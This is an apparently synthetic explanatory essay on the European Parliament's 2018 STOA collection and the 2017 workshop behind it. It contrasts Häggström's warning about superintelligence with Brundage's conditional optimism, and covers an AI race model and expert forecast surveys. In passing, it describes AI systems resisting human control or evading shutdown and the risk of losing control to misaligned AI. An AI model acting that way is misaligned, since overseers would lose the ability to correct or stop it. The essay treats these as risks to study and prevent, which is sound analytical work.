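# The cases for AI catastrophe and for conditional optimism put to the European Parliament in 2018

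## What was the 2018 European Parliament study, and how did it come about?

The European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* is a collection of four short essays on what artificial intelligence (AI) may mean for the future of humanity. The essays are by a computer scientist, a policy researcher, a statistician and a philosopher, who had debated the subject at a workshop in the Parliament in October 2017. The Parliament published the collection on 26 March 2018. Olle Häggström, the statistician, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and that people should start working to prevent it long before such a machine is in sight. Miles Brundage, the policy researcher, argued that AI could make human life enormously better if people first overcome certain technical, ethical and political dangers.

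Brundage chose to examine the benefits of advanced AI and Häggström the danger, but each acknowledged the other's case. In Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, the Spanish edition of the collection, Brundage grants that nobody can be sure humans will survive to enjoy advanced AI, and Häggström grants that its arrival may be the best thing that ever happens to humanity if people prepare for it carefully enough.

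### The terms they used

Most AI systems of 2018 did one kind of job. One program could beat the best human players of the board game Go, and another could translate text for millions of users at once, but the Go program could not translate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human-level ability across the whole range of tasks people do. Häggström's essay lists examples of these tasks, from chess and software development to basketball, cooking and dinner-party conversation. A superintelligence is a machine that clearly exceeds people across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence.

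An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might, even if everyone survived. Brundage raised a possibility like this tyranny when he warned that an authoritarian state could use AI to automate surveillance and the suppression of dissent.

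AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that accord with human values. Häggström divided it into a technical problem, how to give a machine the desired goals, and an ethical one, which goals those should be and who gets to decide. Brundage wrote instead of the control problem, a term he took from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* both men cite. He used it to mean ensuring that AI systems do what we want without causing harm while they learn, misinterpreting people's requests or resisting human control. The two terms overlap considerably, but alignment concerns a machine's goals, while the control problem also covers whether people can still correct it or switch it off.

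### STOA and its readers

The workshop and the collection were projects of Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), the European Parliament body that commissions studies for the Parliament's members. STOA grew out of a resolution that the Parliament passed in October 1985. According to TAB-Brief's *Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) des Europäischen Parlaments* (2014), a German account of STOA's history, the Parliament said in the resolution that committees and political groups needed technical information that only an independent office could supply. STOA began work in March 1987, initially for an 18-month trial.

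A panel of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) decides what STOA does and is politically responsible for it. In 2015 the Parliament enlarged this panel to 24 MEPs from eight committees. Kuljanic and McCormack (2016) welcomed the change because it brought STOA closer to the committees where MEPs work on legislation. The panel has since grown to 27 members from 11 committees, according to *European Parliament*, a profile by EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices. Under the panel's direction, officials and outside experts carry out technology assessments (studies of what a technology may do to society and how lawmakers could respond), do longer-term work that STOA calls scientific foresight, and organise workshops.

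The collection is intended for MEPs and their staff, as STOA's standard notice states. In the English wording used in European Parliament (2020), a later STOA study on AI ethics, the document is "background material to assist them in their parliamentary work", and its content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)". The 2018 collection has the same notice in Spanish, with the usual warning that the opinions do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's official position. The collection is a European Parliament study in the sense that the Parliament published it, but the Parliament never endorsed its contents.

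### Robots on the agenda

The European Parliament began serious work on AI in early 2017, starting with robotics. On 16 February it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, led by the MEP Mady Delvaux. The resolution dealt mainly with civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes damage, and with the effects of robots on health, employment, transport and privacy. According to *Robots and artificial intelligence*, a statement by the Greens/EFA group, MEPs also called for a European agency to follow the development of robotics and AI, stressed the importance of legal access to the source code of AI programs, and urged the European Commission to respond quickly. The Commission proposes EU laws, so a resolution of this kind is a request. A public consultation on the report followed and, according to Knowledge4Innovation (2017), ran until 30 April.

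María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP from the liberal ALDE group and a member of the STOA panel, had seen colleagues encounter ideas such as "electronic personality", perhaps for the first time. In her foreword to the collection, she writes that she asked STOA for an event because useful laws on AI would have to be based on a dialogue with experts. She wanted participants to discuss whether one can be optimistic about AI and trust it to benefit society.

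STOA adopted that framing. The event's full title was "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" Philip Boucher, the STOA official responsible for the project, announced it in *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?* (Boucher, 2017), where he described a divided public debate. He put the entrepreneur Elon Musk on the worried side, for calling AI an existential threat, and Bill Gates on the hopeful side, for predicting that it would make people more productive and creative, but added that both men saw dangers as well as opportunities. A month later, a news report on AI and the EU instead listed Gates with Musk and Stephen Hawking among those who feared that AI could escape human control.

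### The workshop of 19 October 2017

The workshop took place at the Parliament in Brussels. It was streamed on the web and open to anyone who registered. Eva Kaili, a Greek MEP who chaired STOA, welcomed the audience and said that the EU should take a leading role in thinking about new technology. Giménez Barbat then introduced the main speaker, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) reports that Pinker used long-run measurements of human wellbeing to claim that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. This was the subject of his then-forthcoming book, *Enlightenment Now*.

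Four panellists then addressed whether such optimism was rational in the case of AI. They were Brundage, Häggström, the computer scientist Peter J. Bentley of University College London, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz. The panel deliberately drew on four disciplines. Boucher (2018) presented the finished essays in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, where he wrote that engineers are well placed to judge what is technically possible, that social scientists are needed to understand how a technology develops in society, and that scholars from different traditions often lack a common language for settling their disagreements. The programme ended with questions from the audience and a general debate.

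Four days after the debate, Häggström (2017) reported on his blog, in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, that the event had turned out OK, all things considered, and that he had enjoyed debating with Pinker, Brundage and Metzinger. He deliberately left Bentley off the list, and complained in a footnote that Bentley had interrupted others and shown as much disdain as he could for opposing views. Pinker and Bentley both thought the danger from superintelligence did not deserve serious attention. Bentley was certain that no such machine would ever exist, while Pinker saw no reason why anyone would build one with harmful goals. Häggström would have liked more time on the subject.

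Beginning with Pinker also had a drawback, because past progress in health and safety bears only indirectly on a technology without precedent. In *Pinker is dangerous* (2017), Björn Bengtsson objected that the lecture left out every graph of a harmful trend. Bengtsson is a friend of Häggström's who later commented on the draft of his essay, so he was hardly a neutral observer, but his complaint can be checked against the recording. Häggström himself objected to the vocabulary. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), he recalled that the prominence of the words "optimism" and "pessimism" in the event's marketing had provoked him into discussing them.

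### A commissioner's complaint

While the speakers were turning their talks into essays, STOA heard a blunter case for optimism. On 21 November 2017 Carlos Moedas, the EU's commissioner for research, told its members that anyone who looked up AI would find the results "astonishingly pessimistic". He said that nine in ten articles about AI were negative, many of them alarmist or even hysterical. Moedas called himself a techno-optimist. According to Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news report on the speech, he suggested that there would be time later to act against abuses, and that it would be wrong to fear the technology and forgo its benefits.

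Moedas was probably speaking at STOA's annual lecture, which according to Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie (2017) was about media and misinformation in the age of AI and marked STOA's thirtieth anniversary. His main example was newspaper reports that two programs at Facebook had invented their own language and that their alarmed creators had shut them down. The programs had in fact developed a kind of shorthand, and Facebook said it stopped them mostly because they were not doing what it required. The example was a fair criticism of the press, but it does not address the argument Häggström had made to STOA a month before, which was about machines that nobody had yet built and did not depend on any newspaper story.

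### The volume of March 2018

Häggström, Brundage, Bentley and Metzinger each sent STOA a paper after the workshop. Pinker did not, but he wrote an endorsement calling the result a "superb collection", although Häggström criticises him in it by name. Giménez Barbat wrote the foreword and Boucher an introduction, which PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels debate platform, reprinted in English. Boucher explains in the introduction that the authors had "carte blanche" to decide what to argue and how.

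The European Parliament catalogued the publication as an "In-Depth Analysis", but also described it on the same page as "four opinion pieces" with "diverging perspectives", which is more accurate. The essays by Bentley, Brundage and Häggström run to seven or eight pages each, including references. The publication has no closing chapter in which an editor compares the essays, and the four authors made no joint recommendation. Boucher did give his own view in the introduction, writing that if there were a single rational position on the future of AI, it would be more nuanced than "unbridled optimism or crippling fear".

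Their positions, as they stand in the published essays, are these:

- Bentley holds that AI consists of specialised tools, that every gain in intelligence takes hard work and long testing, and that talk of a threat to humanity is science fiction.
- Brundage defends what he calls conditional optimism. If humanity gets past the dangers, AI could speed up useful work of almost every kind, help people and states to cooperate, and free everyone from labour they do not want.
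- Häggström argues that superintelligence may well arrive, at a date nobody can predict, and that its goals may not match ours. He does not forecast a disaster. He thinks one plausible enough that people should be working out how to prevent it.
- Metzinger sets the question of optimism aside and gives the EU a list of recommendations, beginning with a European charter on AI.

### Häggström and Brundage in 2017 and 2018

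Häggström was professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and had become known for his work in probability theory. He belonged to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and the interview series Cast IT (2017), which recorded a conversation with him in May 2017, introduced him as a leading Swedish public intellectual. His book *Here Be Dragons*, published by Oxford University Press in 2016, surveyed the hazards of emerging technologies, including AI. In a lecture announcement on his blog in February 2018, Häggström (2018) likened the prevailing attitude to research and development to "running blindfolded at full speed through a minefield". He was more measured in the abstract of a June 2017 talk, *Should Apocalyptic AI Scenarios Be Taken Seriously?*, where he promised a "cool-headed and balanced evaluation" of whether such scenarios deserve attention.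 At the time of the Brussels workshop, he was running a programme on existential risk at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, with guest researchers from abroad.

Häggström had also spoken about AI at the Parliament before. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green MEP who was later his group's spokesman on the robotics resolution, hosted a talk by Häggström on the risks of AI and how to manage them. The poster, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the date as 21 April and the room as A5E1, but doesn't give the year. It was almost certainly 2016, because the poster carries the subtitle of *Here Be Dragons*, which had come out that January. Also, 21 April was a Thursday in 2016 but a Friday in 2017, when most MEPs would have left Brussels for the weekend. If so, the talk took place about ten months before the vote on the robotics resolution.

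Brundage was a policy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. His earlier work included a paper on how AI might affect work, education and leisure. He was also the first-named author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on how criminals and governments might abuse the technology, which appeared in February 2018, a month before the STOA collection. He wrote a hopeful essay because, as he observed in the opening of *Scaling Up Humanity*, its English original, the risks had received a lot of attention but there was "little systematic discussion" of how exactly the technology could do good over the long run.

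Häggström and Brundage came from different disciplines but belonged to the same small research community. Both relied on the same book by Bostrom and the same 2017 survey of AI researchers. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford colleague whom Brundage thanks for comments on his ideas, spent that autumn in Gothenburg as a guest professor in Häggström's programme.

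## What did the two authors mean by optimism, and what had to go right?

STOA asked its speakers whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI, and their answers depended on what they meant by optimism. Pinker treated it as a conclusion from history. Häggström at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms, then found a sense in which he could accept it. Brundage wrote only about what AI could do for humanity if people first dealt with its dangers. Although Brundage's essay was hopeful and Häggström's was about catastrophe, the two therefore disagreed much less than one might expect.

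### Optimism from past progress

According to Boucher's summary of the lecture, Pinker inferred further improvement from past progress. Such an inference depends on which trends one picks. Boucher had pointed out in his announcement of the workshop that people can argue rationally for optimism or pessimism about humanity's future, depending on whether they care most about, say, poverty, violence, biodiversity or carbon dioxide.

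A trend also supports a forecast only for as long as its causes persist. Safety has long been improving partly because people learn from accidents. In January 2018 Häggström quoted on his blog an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark gave the examples of fire, which led people to invent fire extinguishers, and cars, which led to seat belts and airbags. Tegmark called learning from mistakes "a terrible strategy" when the end of the world is at stake. Humanity's record of survival is also weak evidence that it will keep surviving, since any species that can look back on its history has not gone extinct.

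According to Häggström's essay in Bentley and colleagues, Pinker said during the Brussels debate that only a madman would build a swarm of robots that use facial recognition to target people, and that madmen get no chance to build one because large teams now do the engineering. Häggström called this irrational optimism. A large team built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and states have been developing weapons of mass destruction for more than 70 years. Pinker relied on history elsewhere, but here it is evidence against his claim.

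Still, Pinker did not think that progress arrives by itself. In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) repeated the economist Paul Romer's distinction between complacent optimism, like that of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism, like that of a child who wants a treehouse and knows that building it will take wood, nails and the help of friends. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Steven Pinker’s Radical Brand of ‘Contingent Optimism’*, he preferred the word "possibilist" to "optimist". He said that climate change was solvable if people put a price on carbon emissions and pursued low-carbon energy, and called his position "a contingent optimism". He set no comparable conditions for superintelligence, because he did not take its dangers seriously.

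### Häggström's second thoughts

Häggström regarded "both optimism and pessimism as biased distortions of the evidence at hand" (*On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, 2024). By this definition, an optimist thinks a good outcome is more likely than the evidence supports, so "rational optimist" is a contradiction in terms. Someone who puts the probability of a good outcome at 99%, and has the evidence to justify that figure, is well informed rather than optimistic.

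On reflection, Häggström accepted a different kind of optimism as rational. Such an optimist has an "epistemically well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties", accepts that the future is not fixed, and acts on the working assumption that the chances of a good future may depend on what people do today. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check this for a single event like the arrival of superintelligence, so in practice his requirement means admitting wide uncertainty and claiming no more than the evidence allows.

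Häggström grants that the working assumption may be false, because the world may be so chaotic that nobody can tell whether a given action makes a good future more or less likely. He adopts the assumption anyway, because we don't know that the world is like this. People who try to improve the future lose only their effort if our actions make no predictable difference, but people who give up may lose a great deal if our actions do matter. This reasoning is sound as long as the effort is small compared with what is at stake and trying is not itself likely to do harm. People can accept it as a reason to act whether their forecast is gloomy or cheerful.

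### Brundage's conditions

Brundage states early in his essay that he is not trying to determine what is likely to happen, only what AI could do for human wellbeing if people overcome its dangers. In Bentley and colleagues he gives a short section to these dangers, and overcoming them comes down to four conditions:

- People have to solve the control problem, so that AI systems do what we want and stay under human control. Brundage calls this perhaps the most important condition. He thought it unlikely that the limited systems of 2018 would do anything as extreme as evading a shutdown, but he considered a solution essential before much more powerful systems could benefit society.
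- People have to avoid an undue concentration of power and wealth.
- Developers must not get into races in which they neglect safety to gain an advantage.
- People have to prevent harmful uses of AI, both malicious and accidental. His example of accidental harm is algorithmic bias, where a program treats some groups unfairly although nobody intended it to.

Brundage then assumes that all of this has gone well, to concentrate on what advanced AI could offer: faster completion of useful work, better cooperation, and a life without unwanted labour. His four conditions are not a complete list of what has to go right, because in his conclusion he returns to the dangers and adds more. Countries could fight over their shares of the benefits and lose sight of the much larger gains available to everyone. People could also adopt an AI system that seems at first to reflect their values but eventually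 leaves culture stagnant and humans feeble.

They are still relevant, however. The Windows on Theory blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how AI could go badly wrong within a few years, through catastrophic misuse, loss of control over misaligned AI, or the concentration of power among a few people.

Brundage describes the results he wants but says little about how to get them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could stop competition from producing a future that almost no one would have chosen, as competitive pressure brought about the rise of agriculture. In principle, a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could stop it. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could. If that is right, Brundage's condition about races is very demanding, because none of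 the three is assured.

Romer had already used the term "conditional optimism" in 2016, about climate change, and later restated his view in *Conditional Optimism*. Brundage does not cite him. An important difference between their claims is that Romer was optimistic about the condition as well as the result. He argued that small changes in incentives, such as a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily, would redirect innovation so easily that the change would seem painless in retrospect. Brundage says only that he knows of no reason why the difficulties of controlling AI should be impossible to overcome, and never suggests that doing so will be easy or cheap.

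### What the conditional claim leaves open

A claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold does not show how likely they are to hold. Suppose two MEPs read Brundage's essay and both conclude that an extremely good outcome has a 90% chance if his conditions hold and is impossible if they fail. One thinks the conditions have an 80% chance of holding, which puts the probability of an extremely good outcome at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The other gives them a 10% chance, which puts it at 9%. Both accept everything in the essay, but the first will look forward to advanced AI and the second will probably want to stop it.

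Brundage claims less than these MEPs, since he puts no number on the chance of success even when the conditions hold. Häggström noticed this in his March 2018 blog review of the collection. He contrasted Brundage's position with "plain old optimism", the belief that a breakthrough in AI will have good consequences. He read Brundage as saying that if AI does not destroy humanity or ruin its prospects, "there's a chance the outcome will be very, very good".

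Häggström's essay is about what may happen if the conditions fail, particularly if people do not solve the control problem. Suppose the conditions have a 70% chance of holding, that an extremely good outcome follows in 90% of the cases where they do, and that a catastrophe follows in a third of the cases where they don't. The probability of an extremely good outcome is then 63% and that of a catastrophe is 10%, with the remaining 27% for outcomes in between. Anyone with these estimates should agree with Brundage that AI could be wonderful, and with Häggström that people should be working to prevent a disaster. Häggström's argument does not depend on the probability of catastrophe being as high as 10%. Boucher and Lawrie report that he told the workshop the risks of significant harm may be small and poorly understood, but are serious enough to demand attention.

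Estimating the chance that all the conditions hold is harder than estimating the chance of each one. If each of the four has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 41%. If they either all hold or all fail, it is 80%, and if no two ever fail together, it is 20%. They are certainly not independent. A race, for example, leaves developers less time to solve the control problem, so if one condition fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

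### Does Brundage assume the hard part?

An obvious objection is that Brundage has assumed away everything that makes AI worrying. He assumes that people can control their machines, share power, avoid races and prevent misuse. These conditions come close to a definition of success, so it is hardly surprising that things go well once they are met. A reader who finishes the essay hopeful may have forgotten that he assumed them.

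Brundage anticipated the charge of begging the question. He writes that his essay examines one side of the ledger in more detail and is not meant as a prediction. This is a fair answer, because the conditions do not determine how large the benefits would be. A safe, fairly distributed technology could still be only modestly useful, and Brundage gives reasons for thinking that AI would be far more than that. The size of the benefits also matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on meeting the conditions, or asking how much humanity would lose by never building advanced AI. Few people were working on the benefits, and the situation does not seem to have improved much. According to *Positive visions for AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, visions of the benefits "paradoxically shrunk" as the technology drew nearer, partly because people who feared extinction concentrated on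 avoiding it.

The reply is weaker if AI's risks and benefits affect each other, and I think they clearly do. Governments might prevent malicious uses by watching everyone, or end a race between developers by giving one of them a monopoly. The benefits would then be smaller, or go to fewer people, than Brundage describes.

Timing is also a problem. Brundage expects AI to help rival groups cooperate, but they need to cooperate before they have such AI to avoid a dangerous race to build it. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed Brundage for his podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions, in January 2018, and they discussed whether people can create safe AI without global coordination. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a partial answer. A superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of the problems that come with rapid progress in AI, but other problems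 will come first, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. So humans probably have to meet at least Brundage's third condition largely by themselves.

### A model of a race

Brundage's main source on races is *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. They issued it as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report in 2013, and Brundage cites the version published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

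In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

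How tempting it is to skimp on safety depends on two numbers, *µ* and *e*. When *µ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping. The enmity between the teams is *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

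Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has now made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

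*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety and the risk is zero.

Suppose there are two teams and *µ* and *e* are both 1. If both teams choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and succeeds in nine-tenths of those cases, which raises its chance of success to nearly 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a team that went down to 0.4 would reduce its chance of success from 25% to about 24%. The probability of disaster is now 50%. Both teams would be better off at total safety, but neither can restore that situation alone. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

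More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If teams know their own capability, weak ones take large risks to catch up. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With *e* at 1, a team that is ahead of the runner-up by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so a close race is very risky. When *µ* is 1, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

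| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, for instance, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

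The percentages are not estimates of any real danger, because nobody knows the true values of *µ* and *e*. The model also assumes that a team always gains speed by giving up safety. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the objection that developers may need a certain amount of safety for their AI to work in the real world. This is plausible for faults that customers would notice, but less reassuring for a fault that appears only after the system has become powerful. The same discussion includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model, which currently has none and so cannot show whether regulation would help. The model does show that teams who all understand the danger, and would all prefer to avoid it, can still create it by competing. This is a good reason for Brundage to list races separately from the control problem, since developers who know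 how to build a safe system may still decide that they don't have time to do so.

Some of these remedies conflict with Brundage's other hopes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, making agreements and merging teams, and they sum up the first part of this advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." But merging the leading developers would concentrate power, which Brundage wanted to avoid. He also hoped that AI could monitor whether states were keeping their agreements. In the model, the risk rises when teams know about each other's capability, but not when they know about each other's precautions. An inspector who examines a project's safety, however, will usually learn how advanced it is. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to the safest case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was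 to build. Developers now compare their systems on public tests, so their ignorance offers much less protection.

### Pessimism that fulfils itself

Six years after the STOA collection, Häggström wrote about optimism again on his blog. He still opposed bias in either direction, but since every judgement about the future of AI is uncertain, he asked whether it would be worse to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may cause researchers and the public to give up.

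Häggström had worried about the second danger in 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI alignment research, declared publicly that humanity had little chance of surviving. Häggström wondered whether this would demoralise the people working on the problem. He changed his mind in 2023 because of a diagram by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Olah arranged the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P vs NP in between, and stressed the importance of narrowing the uncertainty. Häggström concluded that if Yudkowsky's long experience had convinced him that the problem was extremely hard, he should say so, because otherwise a developer might release a system that looked safe in the laboratory but was not.

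Häggström then separated pessimism about solving the technical alignment problem from pessimism about our ability to agree not to build an AI that might wipe us out, a distinction he credits to Yudkowsky. Beliefs about alignment have little effect on how hard it is. Pessimism might discourage some researchers, but he expects them to keep working on the problem because it is so interesting. An agreement to hold back, however, consists largely of trust that others will hold back too. A company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to restrain itself, so undue pessimism about agreement can cause the very race that people expect. Häggström considers this much more lethal than undue pessimism about alignment.

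Whether he is right depends on what the competitors want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries each give a value of 3 to holding back together, 1 to racing together, 2 to racing alone and 0 to holding back alone. A country that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of holding back does better on average by holding back too (1.8 against 1.6). If it thinks the chance is only 40%, it does better by racing (1.4 against 1.2), so pessimism about cooperation can cause a race. But if racing alone is worth 4, because the winner would dominate the world, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone will not solve it. The countries would need a way to detect and punish anyone who broke an agreement.

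Häggström's example was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment but extremely pessimistic about an agreement with China, and recommended that the United States race towards AGI as fast as possible. Häggström called the combination "super dangerous". A reader asked in the comments why China might be more cooperative than Aschenbrenner thought. Häggström answered that he had little evidence either way, but that the Chinese Communist Party was already nervous about giving its technology companies too much power and might not want an AI that could rival its leader. The reader objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast could hold even if China's leaders feared the destruction of the world. The reader suspected a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might still race because they feared falling behind even more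 and because compliance with an agreement would be hard to monitor. Häggström agreed that China's leaders would face conflicting incentives, but replied that how they framed the problem could determine what they did, and that Aschenbrenner had been far too certain that they would see it as he did.

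## Can machines more intelligent than people be built, and when?

Bentley was sure that nobody would build superintelligence. Häggström thought it could be built at any time this century, or later, or never. Their disagreement also matters to Brundage's essay, because he had in mind AI far more powerful than the systems of 2018.

### Why it seems possible in principle

In Bentley and colleagues, Häggström argues for the possibility of superintelligence in a few short steps:

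1. The human mind comes from a physical brain, with no divine spark or other magic.
2. When biological evolution produced that brain, it was very unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence.
3. Some other arrangements of matter would therefore be more intelligent than we are.
4. A computer could simulate such an arrangement, so a suitable program would be superintelligent.

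The claim about evolution is hard to dispute. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, and intelligence helps only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A human brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a person gets from food, two limits that engineers can ignore when they build machines.

The best arrangement might be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest person, in which case it would hardly count as superintelligence. But people can copy software and run it faster, as Brundage stresses in his essay. Probably, a thousand copies of an expert, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would clearly surpass human abilities.

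Häggström supports the step to computers with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. The thesis is only about calculations, so he also needs to assume that a computer can calculate what a brain will do. Most scientists consider this plausible, though a few, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, have denied it. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can reject the argument at the start, but they would have to believe that the soul does our chess, engineering and planning as well as our feeling.

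"Possible in principle" is a weak conclusion, since the program might be too hard to find or need a bigger computer than anyone can build. Häggström says we do not know how hard it is to find. He lists several approaches: deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data; genetic programming, in which programs compete and mutate; hand-written reasoning rules; and imitation of the human brain. He admits that progress towards AGI had been much less impressive than progress on single tasks, but thinks it unfair to call it zero. His example is a program that had learned to play a range of Atari video games, a small step up from playing only one.

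### What the experts expected

For the date, Häggström turned to two surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 when they expected a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. The respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, or ticked "never". The medians were:

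| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
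| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who attended conferences on AGI were unusually likely to believe in it, and they supplied 42% of the replies, which helps to explain the early overall median. Häggström sensibly used the figures for the most cited researchers, but he presented them as the estimates of the hundred most cited in the world when only 29 of the hundred had answered. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level AI was 50%. They disagreed enormously about the date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

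Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a less self-selected group. In May and June 2016 they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom, asking when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061.

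These answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date moved to 122 years away. The two answers are inconsistent, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. The answers also varied with where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years.

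Both groups of researchers also asked experts how good or bad the outcome would be. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an existential catastrophe, although the most cited researchers gave 8%. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median probability was 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% for an extremely good one. Few experts in either survey would have found Häggström's worry or Brundage's hope absurd.

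In later surveys, researchers expected human-level AI sooner. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. This time 2,778 researchers took part, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The wording still had a large effect on the dates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a looser question about how AI would affect society by 2040, and the median expert expected an effect comparable to that of a "technology of the century".

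People whose answers move by 77 years when the question changes slightly do not know when AGI will arrive. Their disagreement is good evidence for Häggström's point that no one is entitled to be sure. He adds a warning from an article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that an uncertain date is not necessarily a distant one. If you have no idea when in the next hundred years something will happen, and so spread the probability evenly, you should give it a 10% chance of happening in the next ten. Many people take "nobody knows when" to mean "not in my lifetime", and lawmakers have an obvious incentive to do so.

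### Bentley's three laws

On the video of the workshop, Bentley says of superintelligence, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge." *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, a review of Bostrom's book in *AI Magazine*, called superintelligence an unsubstantiated hypothesis that "belongs more to science fiction than AI". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 18% of respondents chose the answer that no method would ever contribute to human-level AI.

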